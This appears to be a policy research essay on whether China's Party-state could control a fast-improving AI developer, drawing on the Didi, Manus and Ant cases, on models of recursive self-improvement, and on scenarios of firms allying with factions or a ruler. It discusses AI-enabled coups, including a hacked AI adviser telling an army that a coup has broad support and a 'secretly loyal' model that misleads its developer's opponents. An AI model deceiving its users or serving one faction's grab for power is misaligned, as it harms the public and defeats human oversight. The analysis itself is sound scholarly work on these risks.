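| Manus | Meta announces the purchase, 29 December 2025 | NDRC orders the parties to undo the deal after 119 days | Manus becomes independent after 246 days |
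| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Anthropic's accusations, 10 September 2026 | Officials reportedly question staff within 12 days | No known penalty |

The CAC moved fastest against Didi. The ride-hailing company raised $4.4 billion in New York on a Wednesday (TechNode, 2021). Caixin's *China's Cybersecurity Regulator Orders Didi Removed From App Stores* (2021) reports that the CAC opened a cybersecurity review that Friday and ordered app stores to remove the app that Sunday, citing illegal collection of personal data.

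Officials had reportedly warned Didi to delay the listing, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), which translates the CAC's decision. Didi told Reuters that it had not known before the listing that the CAC would investigate it (Munroe, Sun and Murdoch (2021), in *Didi says app takedown may hit revenue, other U.S.-listed Chinese firms probed*). Both accounts may be true, since officials could have advised a delay without mentioning an investigation. If officials gave the warning, they knew the listing was planned but acted only after it had happened.

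The rest of the case moved slowly. Didi announced in May 2022 that it would leave the New York exchange. In July the CAC fined the company, and it fined the chairman, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, one million yuan each. DiDi (2022) said two days later that it "sincerely" accepted the decision.

Beijing took much longer to stop the Manus deal, even though the review began almost immediately after its announcement, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. Meta had time to integrate the company before the order. Officials may have felt little urgency because they could stop the founders from leaving China and reverse the sale later. The 119 days are therefore a poor guide to how quickly Beijing could move in an emergency. But they also leave out an earlier delay, as Manus had announced its move to Singapore in July 2025, about nine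 months before the order.

### Changes without a date

Officials need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. In each of the four cases, they learned of the problem from a public source: a speech, a share listing, an announced purchase or a foreign company's report.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) concluded that Didi's data violations began in June 2015, six years before the review. Didi had illegally collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones and excessively collected 107 million facial-recognition records. Two of the three laws it broke took effect only after the review had started, and in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Mingli Shi objects that the CAC applied the law retroactively. The CAC also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" with earlier instructions, so some officials already knew about some of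 the problems. The six years therefore include time spent tolerating the conduct and writing laws against it, as well as time spent discovering it.

In the reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, officials reached the companies' offices roughly four months after the alleged relaying of requests to Claude began, which gives a shorter estimate of the state's reaction time.

A model that improves inside a company resembles Didi's data collection more than its listing, because no public event marks the day the model becomes able to outhack a ministry. The state's record of stopping visible events within days is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a firm that grew stronger every week without doing anything new.

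### How quickly models improve

METR, an American research organisation, measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of this horizon at roughly four months. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80% success rate, and 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

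These measures are becoming less reliable as models improve. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot properly measure horizons above 16 hours, which Mythos Preview had already reached. The tasks are also mostly about software, so a rising horizon is weak evidence of whether a model could run a factory or predict a minister's decision.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary with who measures it. DeepSeek put V4 Pro about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. An American competitor put Zhipu about five months behind in hacking. None of these testers is neutral. If ability doubles every four months, a two-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable, and an eight-month lead makes it four times as capable.

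The gaps between Chinese developers matter more for Beijing's control over one firm, because a ministry can turn to a domestic rival. These gaps appear small. In the joint cyber assessment of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If these scores were the models' chances of success on one typical task, K3's odds would be about 1.5 times GLM's, a gap of roughly 75 points on CAISI's scale. The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is 460 points. Zhipu's next model appears to have overtaken K3 by September, ending Moonshot's lead after about two months.

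These comparisons cover one skill and only models whose weights are public, and any developer may have a better one in-house.

### AI that improves AI

The gaps could widen much faster if AI did AI research. Developers improve their models partly by finding better algorithms, which reach the same ability with less computing. If the models help find those algorithms, each generation can speed up work on the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion".

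Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why automating research would not be enough to cause one. Improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and research may run short of chips, data or people. The economists ask whether progress could keep accelerating if a developer's staff and computing power stopped growing. By their reckoning, it could if three quantities multiply to more than one:

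return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of algorithms on ability > 1

The first quantity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that go into research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

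Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and

4^(1/16) = 1.09

The engineers' figure is probably too high, and the figure for research as a whole may be even lower because engineering is only one part of it. A 15% gain at each of the 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive. This evidence suggests that the feedback loop exists but is too weak to keep accelerating by itself.

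But the conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The calculation assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year, and the paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If research effort still tripled, 2.5-fold progress would raise the threshold to about 18%. Tenfold progress would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The gain may also be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

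All the productivity figures come from American companies. A Chinese developer could gain more or less than they do from using AI to speed up its own AI research, and officials could not tell which from its published test scores.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why even good test scores might not reveal when improvements in AI start to compound. His model adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps to produce further improvements with how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Above 1, a small gain grows from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 it fades. But just above 1 it grows so slowly that the trend looks ordinary, while a firm with many new chips can progress quickly without any such feedback. An official watching test scores could therefore warn about the wrong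 firm.

However much research a firm does, an extra gain can multiply by the reproduction number at most once per development cycle. If the number is 2 and the cycle lasts six months, the gain can double no faster than every six months. Moonshot takes about six months between major releases, although a firm that used each model internally as soon as it was ready would have a shorter cycle. The acceleration can also end when a particular approach to building AI runs out of improvements.

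### What a four-month lead means

If a model's ability doubles every d months, it grows in t months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

A firm four months ahead of the state has twice the state's ability if ability doubles every four months, and sixteen times if it doubles every month. The same calculation, applied to the delays in past cases, shows how much a model could improve between the event that alerted officials and their response.

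| Delay | Growth if ability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days, as with Ant | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 119 days, as with the Manus order | 2 times | 15 times |
| 246 days, as with Manus's independence | 4 times | about 270 times |

Today's pace would be dangerous mainly if officials went a year or more without noticing anything. At the monthly pace, which would require a fourfold acceleration, an ordinary four-month review would be too slow. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. The survey dates from August 2025, before the recent rise in AI's use for research, so its forecasts may now be too low. The last figure in the table is the least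 realistic because an acceleration might end well before eight months had passed.

None of these ratios measures power. A model with a 32-hour horizon can complete tasks twice as long as one with a 16-hour horizon, but if both can already get into a ministry's email, it may be no better at reading it. Similarly, on CAISI's scale, tripling the odds of success raises a model's success rate from 25% to 50%, but from 99% only to 99.7%. Cunningham and colleagues use an index that also has no natural units, so they have to choose how to convert its points into a quantity that can grow by a percentage.

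A small difference in scores can also matter a great deal. If one model can break into a well-defended network and another narrowly fails, only the first model's firm gets in. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in power. But even a sixteenfold lead in hacking would not give a founder police officers or electricity, and it might not help him if officials had already arrived.

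### What slows a lead

Chips are probably the most important limit on how fast a Chinese firm's lead could grow. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies. Ten thousand AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they had chips to test. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they improve results. The American limits on renting chips abroad would therefore slow a runaway firm as well as the Chinese industry as a whole.

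AI has so far done best at the easier parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the ones within its reach. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, costing about $2,500. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a 4% gain. According to The Decoder, the agents have made only small contributions so far. They started from a highly optimised version, so few easy gains remained.

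Improving only one part of a system also has limited benefits. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, training would still need half as much as before.

Rivals can narrow a lead by copying the leader. Chinese developers publish weights and papers, hire each other's staff and allegedly train on the outputs of other companies' models. Burtsev's model shows how this could speed up the whole industry. If two firms each have a reproduction number of 0.7, neither can sustain its own acceleration. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements, the combined number is 1.2 and both accelerate together. That would be alarming for other reasons, but it would leave the state with two comparable suppliers. Export licences that discouraged developers from publishing their weights could instead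 slow the industry and help the leading firm keep its lead.

Outproducing the state would take longest, because factories and power lines cannot be built as fast as software. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Officials would therefore probably have more time to respond to a firm that was becoming economically indispensable than to one that was becoming dangerous at hacking.

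### What slows the Party-state

Local officials often learn of a problem first and have reasons to keep quiet. In early January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. The city's mayor later told state television that he could release information only after receiving authorisation. The epidemic grew for weeks while warnings stalled, but once the leadership decided to act, the authorities closed off the city of 11 million people on 23 January with about eight hours' notice. Warnings about a frontier AI developer could stall in the same way, because provincial regulators would have to report that a celebrated local company had become a danger.

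Several agencies have authority over the same firm, which can speed up or delay a response. The CAC alone signed the Didi decision, although Shi notes that the privacy law behind the fine leaves enforcement to other departments, such as the industry ministry and the market regulator. Any one agency may therefore be able to act without waiting for the others. But in the Manus case, the Ministry of Commerce, the NDRC and the antitrust regulator all examined the deal. A move against the country's best AI developer would be more contentious, since the planners might want its output while the security services wanted it closed.

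The officials involved would all fear being wrong. One who shuts down a leading laboratory on a false alarm visibly harms China's position in its competition with the United States, and everyone knows who signed the order. One who waits another month may never be blamed, particularly if the evidence is a graph that looks like ordinary progress. A gradually improving model also has no deadline that forces a decision, as a public listing does, so officials can always find a reason to ask for another report.

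Faster research would make these habits a bigger problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a scenario in which the last century's technology arrived on schedule while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help officials read and draft more quickly, but many official procedures have fixed timetables. The legislature's Standing Committee, which approves national mobilisation, normally meets every two months. If a model's capability doubled every month, it could quadruple between two sessions. The police and intelligence services don't have to wait for a session, so the delay mostly affects measures that need public legal authority.

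Beijing could react faster by deciding in advance when a developer must stop training. A rule might automatically require a halt whenever the developer's best internal model exceeded the models available to the ministries by a set amount. Officials would still have to test the internal model at least once per doubling period, or its capability could more than double between tests. At today's pace that means a test every four months, which a small team could manage. If capability doubled every month, officials would have to run twelve tests a year for each developer, and the company may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

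## An AI firm allied with a faction inside the Party-state

Officials might also fail to stop a dangerous AI firm because one of them protects it. The Party-state's officials compete with one another for promotion, and sometimes for survival, and one of them could decide that a powerful developer was more useful to him as an ally than as a problem to report. No public evidence links a leading Chinese AI developer to a faction, meaning a group of officials who promote and protect one another. The argument that such an alliance could form rests on theories of authoritarian rule and on the way other Chinese businesses have used political patrons.

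### Why most threats to rulers come from inside

Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that a dictator has to control the population and share power with the elites who help him rule. The elites are usually the greater danger, because they have troops, information and access to the ruler. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by Svolik cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015).

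In Svolik's theory, elites restrain a ruler mainly by threatening to remove him, so he has a reason to take more power in steps too small for them to notice. Regular committee meetings and fixed terms of office help elites see what he is doing. Svolik's book gave China as an example of a dictatorship with regular changes of leader, but the legislature abolished the president's term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as Party leader in 2022.

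China's clearest case of insiders using force against other insiders came in October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death. His successor, Hua Guofeng, joined with a senior marshal and with Wang Dongxing, who controlled the leaders' bodyguards, to arrest Mao's widow and three other Politburo members in a single evening. They lured some of the four by calling them to a meeting. The operation needed only a small guard unit and surprise.

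A ruler needs guards strong enough to protect him, but such guards are also strong enough to overthrow him. McMahon and Slantchev examine this dilemma with a model of a ruler and a general. The general's competence is θ and his resources are m. Against an opponent with resources M, he wins with probability

θm / (θm + M)

The ruler's own defences count as 1, and an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion, has strength T. A loyal general who defeats the threat enjoys a benefit b, which lies between 0 (death or prison) and 1 (ruling the country). A coup costs him c, and he must still defeat the threat afterwards. Let s be his chance of winning the coup and q his chance of defeating the threat. Loyalty is then worth qb and a coup qs − c, so he rebels if

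q(s − b) > c

A severe threat keeps the general loyal, since he would gain little by seizing a country that is about to fall. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how severe the threat is can always keep the general loyal by choosing the right benefits and resources, though the army may be weaker as a result. The danger comes when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does.

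An AI firm could create a similar gap in knowledge. Suppose b = 0.4, c = 0.1, m = 2 and T = 10. With θ = 1, the left side of the inequality is about 0.04 and the general stays loyal. If a private AI model makes him four times as competent, the left side rises to 0.22 and he rebels. A ruler who knew about the model could cut the general's resources to a quarter and be as safe as before, but one who didn't know would keep funding him, wrongly believing he was harmless.

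### What a firm could offer an insider

A firm could help an official watch his rivals. Suppose he wants to read the messages of 1,000 colleagues who each send 200 a day. Someone who reads 1,000 messages an hour could read 8,000 in a working day, so the official would need 25 readers, any of whom might warn the colleagues. At 50 tokens per message, an AI model would read 10 million tokens a day, which would cost less than $35 even at the price DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro's output. The official would still have to obtain the messages, but a security agency may already have them, and a firm good at hacking could steal them.

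The firm's AI could also predict who would side with whom. Davidson told Filan about a tactic in which plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. This would be less risky if the plotters already knew who was likely to object. With better hacking tools, they could also read a rival's plans or plant evidence for a corruption case against him.

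A firm could also pay its political allies in shares. A luggage maker that holds an indirect stake in DeepSeek through a fund had to disclose the stake because it is a listed company, but an official's cousin who invested through a similar fund would not have to tell anyone. There is no evidence that any relative of an official has invested this way.

Except for the shares, an official can get much of this today from a model with published weights, so a firm can offer something special only if it keeps a better model to itself. If developers stopped publishing weights, access to the best models would depend more on personal relationships with the developers.

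### Business patrons in China

Xiao Jianhua, the financier whom a Shanghai court jailed in 2022, is the best-documented case. According to the court's statement, reported by Global Times, he and his company gave officials shares, property, cash and other assets worth more than 680 million yuan between 2001 and 2021 to evade financial oversight. The court also found that they moved more than 190.9 billion yuan out of insurers between 2013 and 2017. The bribes were therefore worth less than 0.4% of the money moved out of the insurers. The bribery period ends four years after Xiao was removed from Hong Kong, so his company may have kept paying officials after he disappeared.

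The evidence on Ant comes much more from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2021 that politically connected investors stood to profit from Ant's cancelled listing, which had worried the leadership. One was Boyu Capital, whose founders include Jiang Zhicheng, a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Boyu had invested in a Beijing firm that owned about 1% of Ant, according to Asia Business Daily's *WSJ "Delay of Ant Group IPO in China*. That stake would have been worth about $3 billion at the offer price. The Standard's *Princeling ties blamed for halt to Ants IPO* says that Ant's prospectus did not reveal this arrangement. Li Botan, the son-in-law of Jia Qinglin, a former member of the Party's top committee, also held a stake, through three layers of investment vehicles, according to The Hindu's *‘Political links’ led to China blocking Jack Ma’s record IPO*.

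All of these accounts relay the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* notes that Boyu was already a known investor and had played a key part in Ant's $14 billion fundraising in 2018. The Journal's new claims were that regulators had found hidden holdings and that these helped to stop the listing. No official has confirmed either. Boyu has kept enough standing to help lead Manus's fundraising in October 2026.

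Anbang grew within a decade from a small car insurer into the owner of New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel. Press reports said its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, had married a granddaughter of Deng Xiaoping. In 2018 he was sentenced to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement, and regulators took over the company.

The property tycoon Guo Wengui had an ally in Ma Jian, a vice-minister of state security. In December 2018 a court sentenced Ma to life in prison for bribery, insider trading and forcing a business deal. It found that he had used his office to help Guo, who had already left China.

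| Businessman or firm | In court records or official statements | Known from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Jianhua | Bribes worth more than 680 million yuan | Ties to particular leading families |
| Ant | Meetings with regulators and new rules as the reasons for halting the listing | Hidden stakes of political families, and the leadership's concern about them |
| Anbang | Wu Xiaohui's fraud and embezzlement | His marriage into Deng's family, and relatives among the shareholders |
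| Guo Wengui | Bribes to Ma Jian and help from him | How far Ma used the ministry's surveillance for Guo |

Patrons seem to have given these businesses years to grow, but they did not save a business once the top leadership turned against it. An AI firm might need only a few years of protection to develop decisive capability.

### Whether the Party's defences would notice

The Party's anti-corruption investigators are experienced at finding money, but useful advice from an AI model leaves none in an official's bank account. Free access to a model could in principle count as a bribe, because a 2016 judicial interpretation says bribes can include services with a monetary value, such as free travel or club memberships. But an unreleased model has no market price. Even ordinary bribes can go undetected for years. In August 2026 a court jailed a former deputy head of the defence industry regulator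 for ten years over more than 55 million yuan in bribes that began in 2008, according to Zee News' *Xi purges Chinas top generals*.

Investigators also rely on complaints from people who feel cheated. The army recently asked the public to report abuses in the Rocket Force's purchasing, from construction to food, according to Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*. A supplier who loses a contract to a bribe-payer has a reason to complain, but when a founder gives a vice-minister a password to the firm's AI, there is no losing bidder to report it.

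An alliance would still leave some traces. If the official used the model through the firm's servers, the firm might have a record of every question he had asked. Investigators who seized these logs would have better evidence than they usually get from a bribery suspect. The founder could delete the logs, or keep them to deter the official from abandoning him. The official could avoid the firm's logs by running his own copy of the model, but he would need chips and someone to maintain it.

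China's overlapping security agencies are supposed to watch one another. The police, the Ministry of State Security, the discipline inspectors and the army's investigators report upwards separately, so an official who controls one can't easily hide from the rest. This safeguard should work against an alliance between the firm and one agency, especially if that agency suddenly seems to know its rivals' secrets. It would work less well if every agency used that firm's best model. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI adviser that most of the army relies on and have it tell everyone that their coup already has broad support. Agencies would be harder to deceive all at once if they used different suppliers.

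Rotation limits officials to two five-year terms in most senior posts, and the Party often moves them sooner. This breaks up the local friendships that land deals depend on. Rotation would do little against an alliance built on AI, because an official who moved from Zhejiang to Sichuan could still use the firm's systems.

The Party's most drastic defence is to purge senior commanders. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Miao Hua, who ran the commission's political department. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff. The legislature removed both from the state commission on 28 August, leaving two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme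 military command body* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counts more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

Zhang had long been one of Xi's closest military allies and had stayed in office past the usual retirement age, according to Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026). Officials accused him of serious violations of discipline and law, and the army's newspaper said that he and Liu had damaged Xi's authority. Nobody has published evidence of a plot. The case shows that Xi could remove the country's most senior officer without visible resistance and without first proving anything in public. A leader who purges on suspicion could remove an AI firm's ally in the Party-state without knowing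 about the firm's model.

But purges can also create dangers. A general who has seen loyal colleagues disappear has less to gain from loyalty (b in McMahon and Slantchev's model), which in the model makes rebellion more attractive. He also has more reason to want an ally who can warn him of an investigation. The legislature's updated list also dropped Ju Qiansheng, who had commanded the Strategic Support Force, the branch responsible for cyber warfare until 2024. If the state loses commanders who understand hacking, it may be less able to judge a firm that is good at it.

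The ruler also has to rely on someone to conduct the purges. Zhang Shengmin, who led them, is now the commission's only vice-chairman and has joined the Politburo (Wright 2026, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*). Few patrons would be more useful to an AI firm than the man who decides which officers to investigate, so the ruler would need someone else to watch him.

### The firm as a faction's tool

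A faction could use the firm against its rivals without giving the firm much power. For example, a security official who controls investigations that could ruin a founder might leave the founder alone in exchange for the use of an unreleased model. The official would have the police and intercepted messages, and the firm's model could analyze the messages. The state's means of controlling the firm would all still work, but one faction would be using them for its own ends.

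The Party leadership might not notice anything wrong with an alliance between an AI firm and an official, because the firm would be registered, cooperative and patriotic, and the official could call the arrangement a pilot project. The leaders might still wonder why the official's rivals kept losing.

The official would remain the senior partner only as long as the firm needed him more than he needed it. If his success came to depend on the model, he would have to protect the founder whatever the founder asked for. He would also be relying on advice he could not check. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a secretly loyal model could give its developer's opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions, and a founder might mislead his patron in the same way.

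### The faction as the firm's shield

A patron, such as a vice-minister, could also protect a firm from the rest of the state. He could delay an inspection, tell colleagues to leave the firm alone because it was working on a secret project, or warn the founder about a raid, so that the firm wouldn't need to hack government systems to learn of it. Such help would undo several of the state's advantages.

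A patron also raises the founder's chance of succeeding if he defies the state. With the earlier threshold of 17.5%, a founder who rates his own chance at 10% should obey, but he should defy the state if a patron raises that chance to 25%.

However, the patron may not last long enough. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022, and of the six besides Xi, only Zhang Shengmin remains. A founder who had picked one of those six at random as his patron would have had a five in six chance of losing him within four years, or roughly 36% a year. Investigators would then have had the patron's phone and good reason to question his friends. Military leaders are an extreme case, and a provincial official might have lasted longer, but a less senior patron would also offer less protection.

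A firm with decisive AI capability could try to prevent its patron's fall, which Xiao Jianhua and Guo Wengui could not do. It could find out who was investigating him and provide evidence against them first. If this worked, the firm and its patron would protect each other, and investigators would have to bring both down at the same time.

### A ruler who takes sole control

Xi may be the insider with the most to gain from an alliance with an AI firm. He could order the firm to reserve its best model for his own office and give the ministries an older one, citing national security. The firm would no longer be a rival, because its founder would need Xi's permission to use the system his firm had built. The founder could hardly refuse the order, since Xi would control the police, the power grid and travel approvals.

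Sole control would also remove a check on the ruler. A central idea in recent research on dictatorships is that rulers must share power, for example by giving out ministries and legislative seats, to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023). *AI-enabled coups* argues that a head of state could replace officials, and later even the allies who had helped him, with AI systems loyal only to him. A ruler with enough loyal AI labour could also use all of the many legal powers that governments rarely use because they lack the staff.

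The ruler would not have to replace everyone. If a tenth of an army can carry out a coup, a ruler who already commands the army needs even less, because he only has to prevent anyone from removing him. In Svolik's terms, the elites could no longer use the threat of rebellion to make him share power.

Other members of the elite have good reason to object before that happens. But a minister who speaks up bears the risk alone, while all his colleagues share the benefit, so each may wait for another to go first. The recent purges make waiting look wiser. The change would also be hard to see, since an organisation chart doesn't show that one office has a better model than the others.

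Full control is unlikely soon because today's models cannot replace the soldiers who guard the leaders' compound or the officials who run counties, so the ruler would still depend on them. He would also depend on the people who maintain the model, and he would know far less about their work than he knows about a general's. A few engineers, or the founder, would know how the model worked and might be able to change the advice it gave him. He could use a rival firm's model to check that advice, but he would then have to keep at least two developers strong and independent of each other.

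The ruler might take sole control of a firm because he feared that a faction could use it. If he suspected that a security chief had private access to the best model, seizing the firm would be quicker than finding proof. Officials who feared the ruler's sole control would have a reason to protect the firm's independence, or at least to make sure that several agencies had the same model. The ruler might see their efforts as evidence of a conspiracy.
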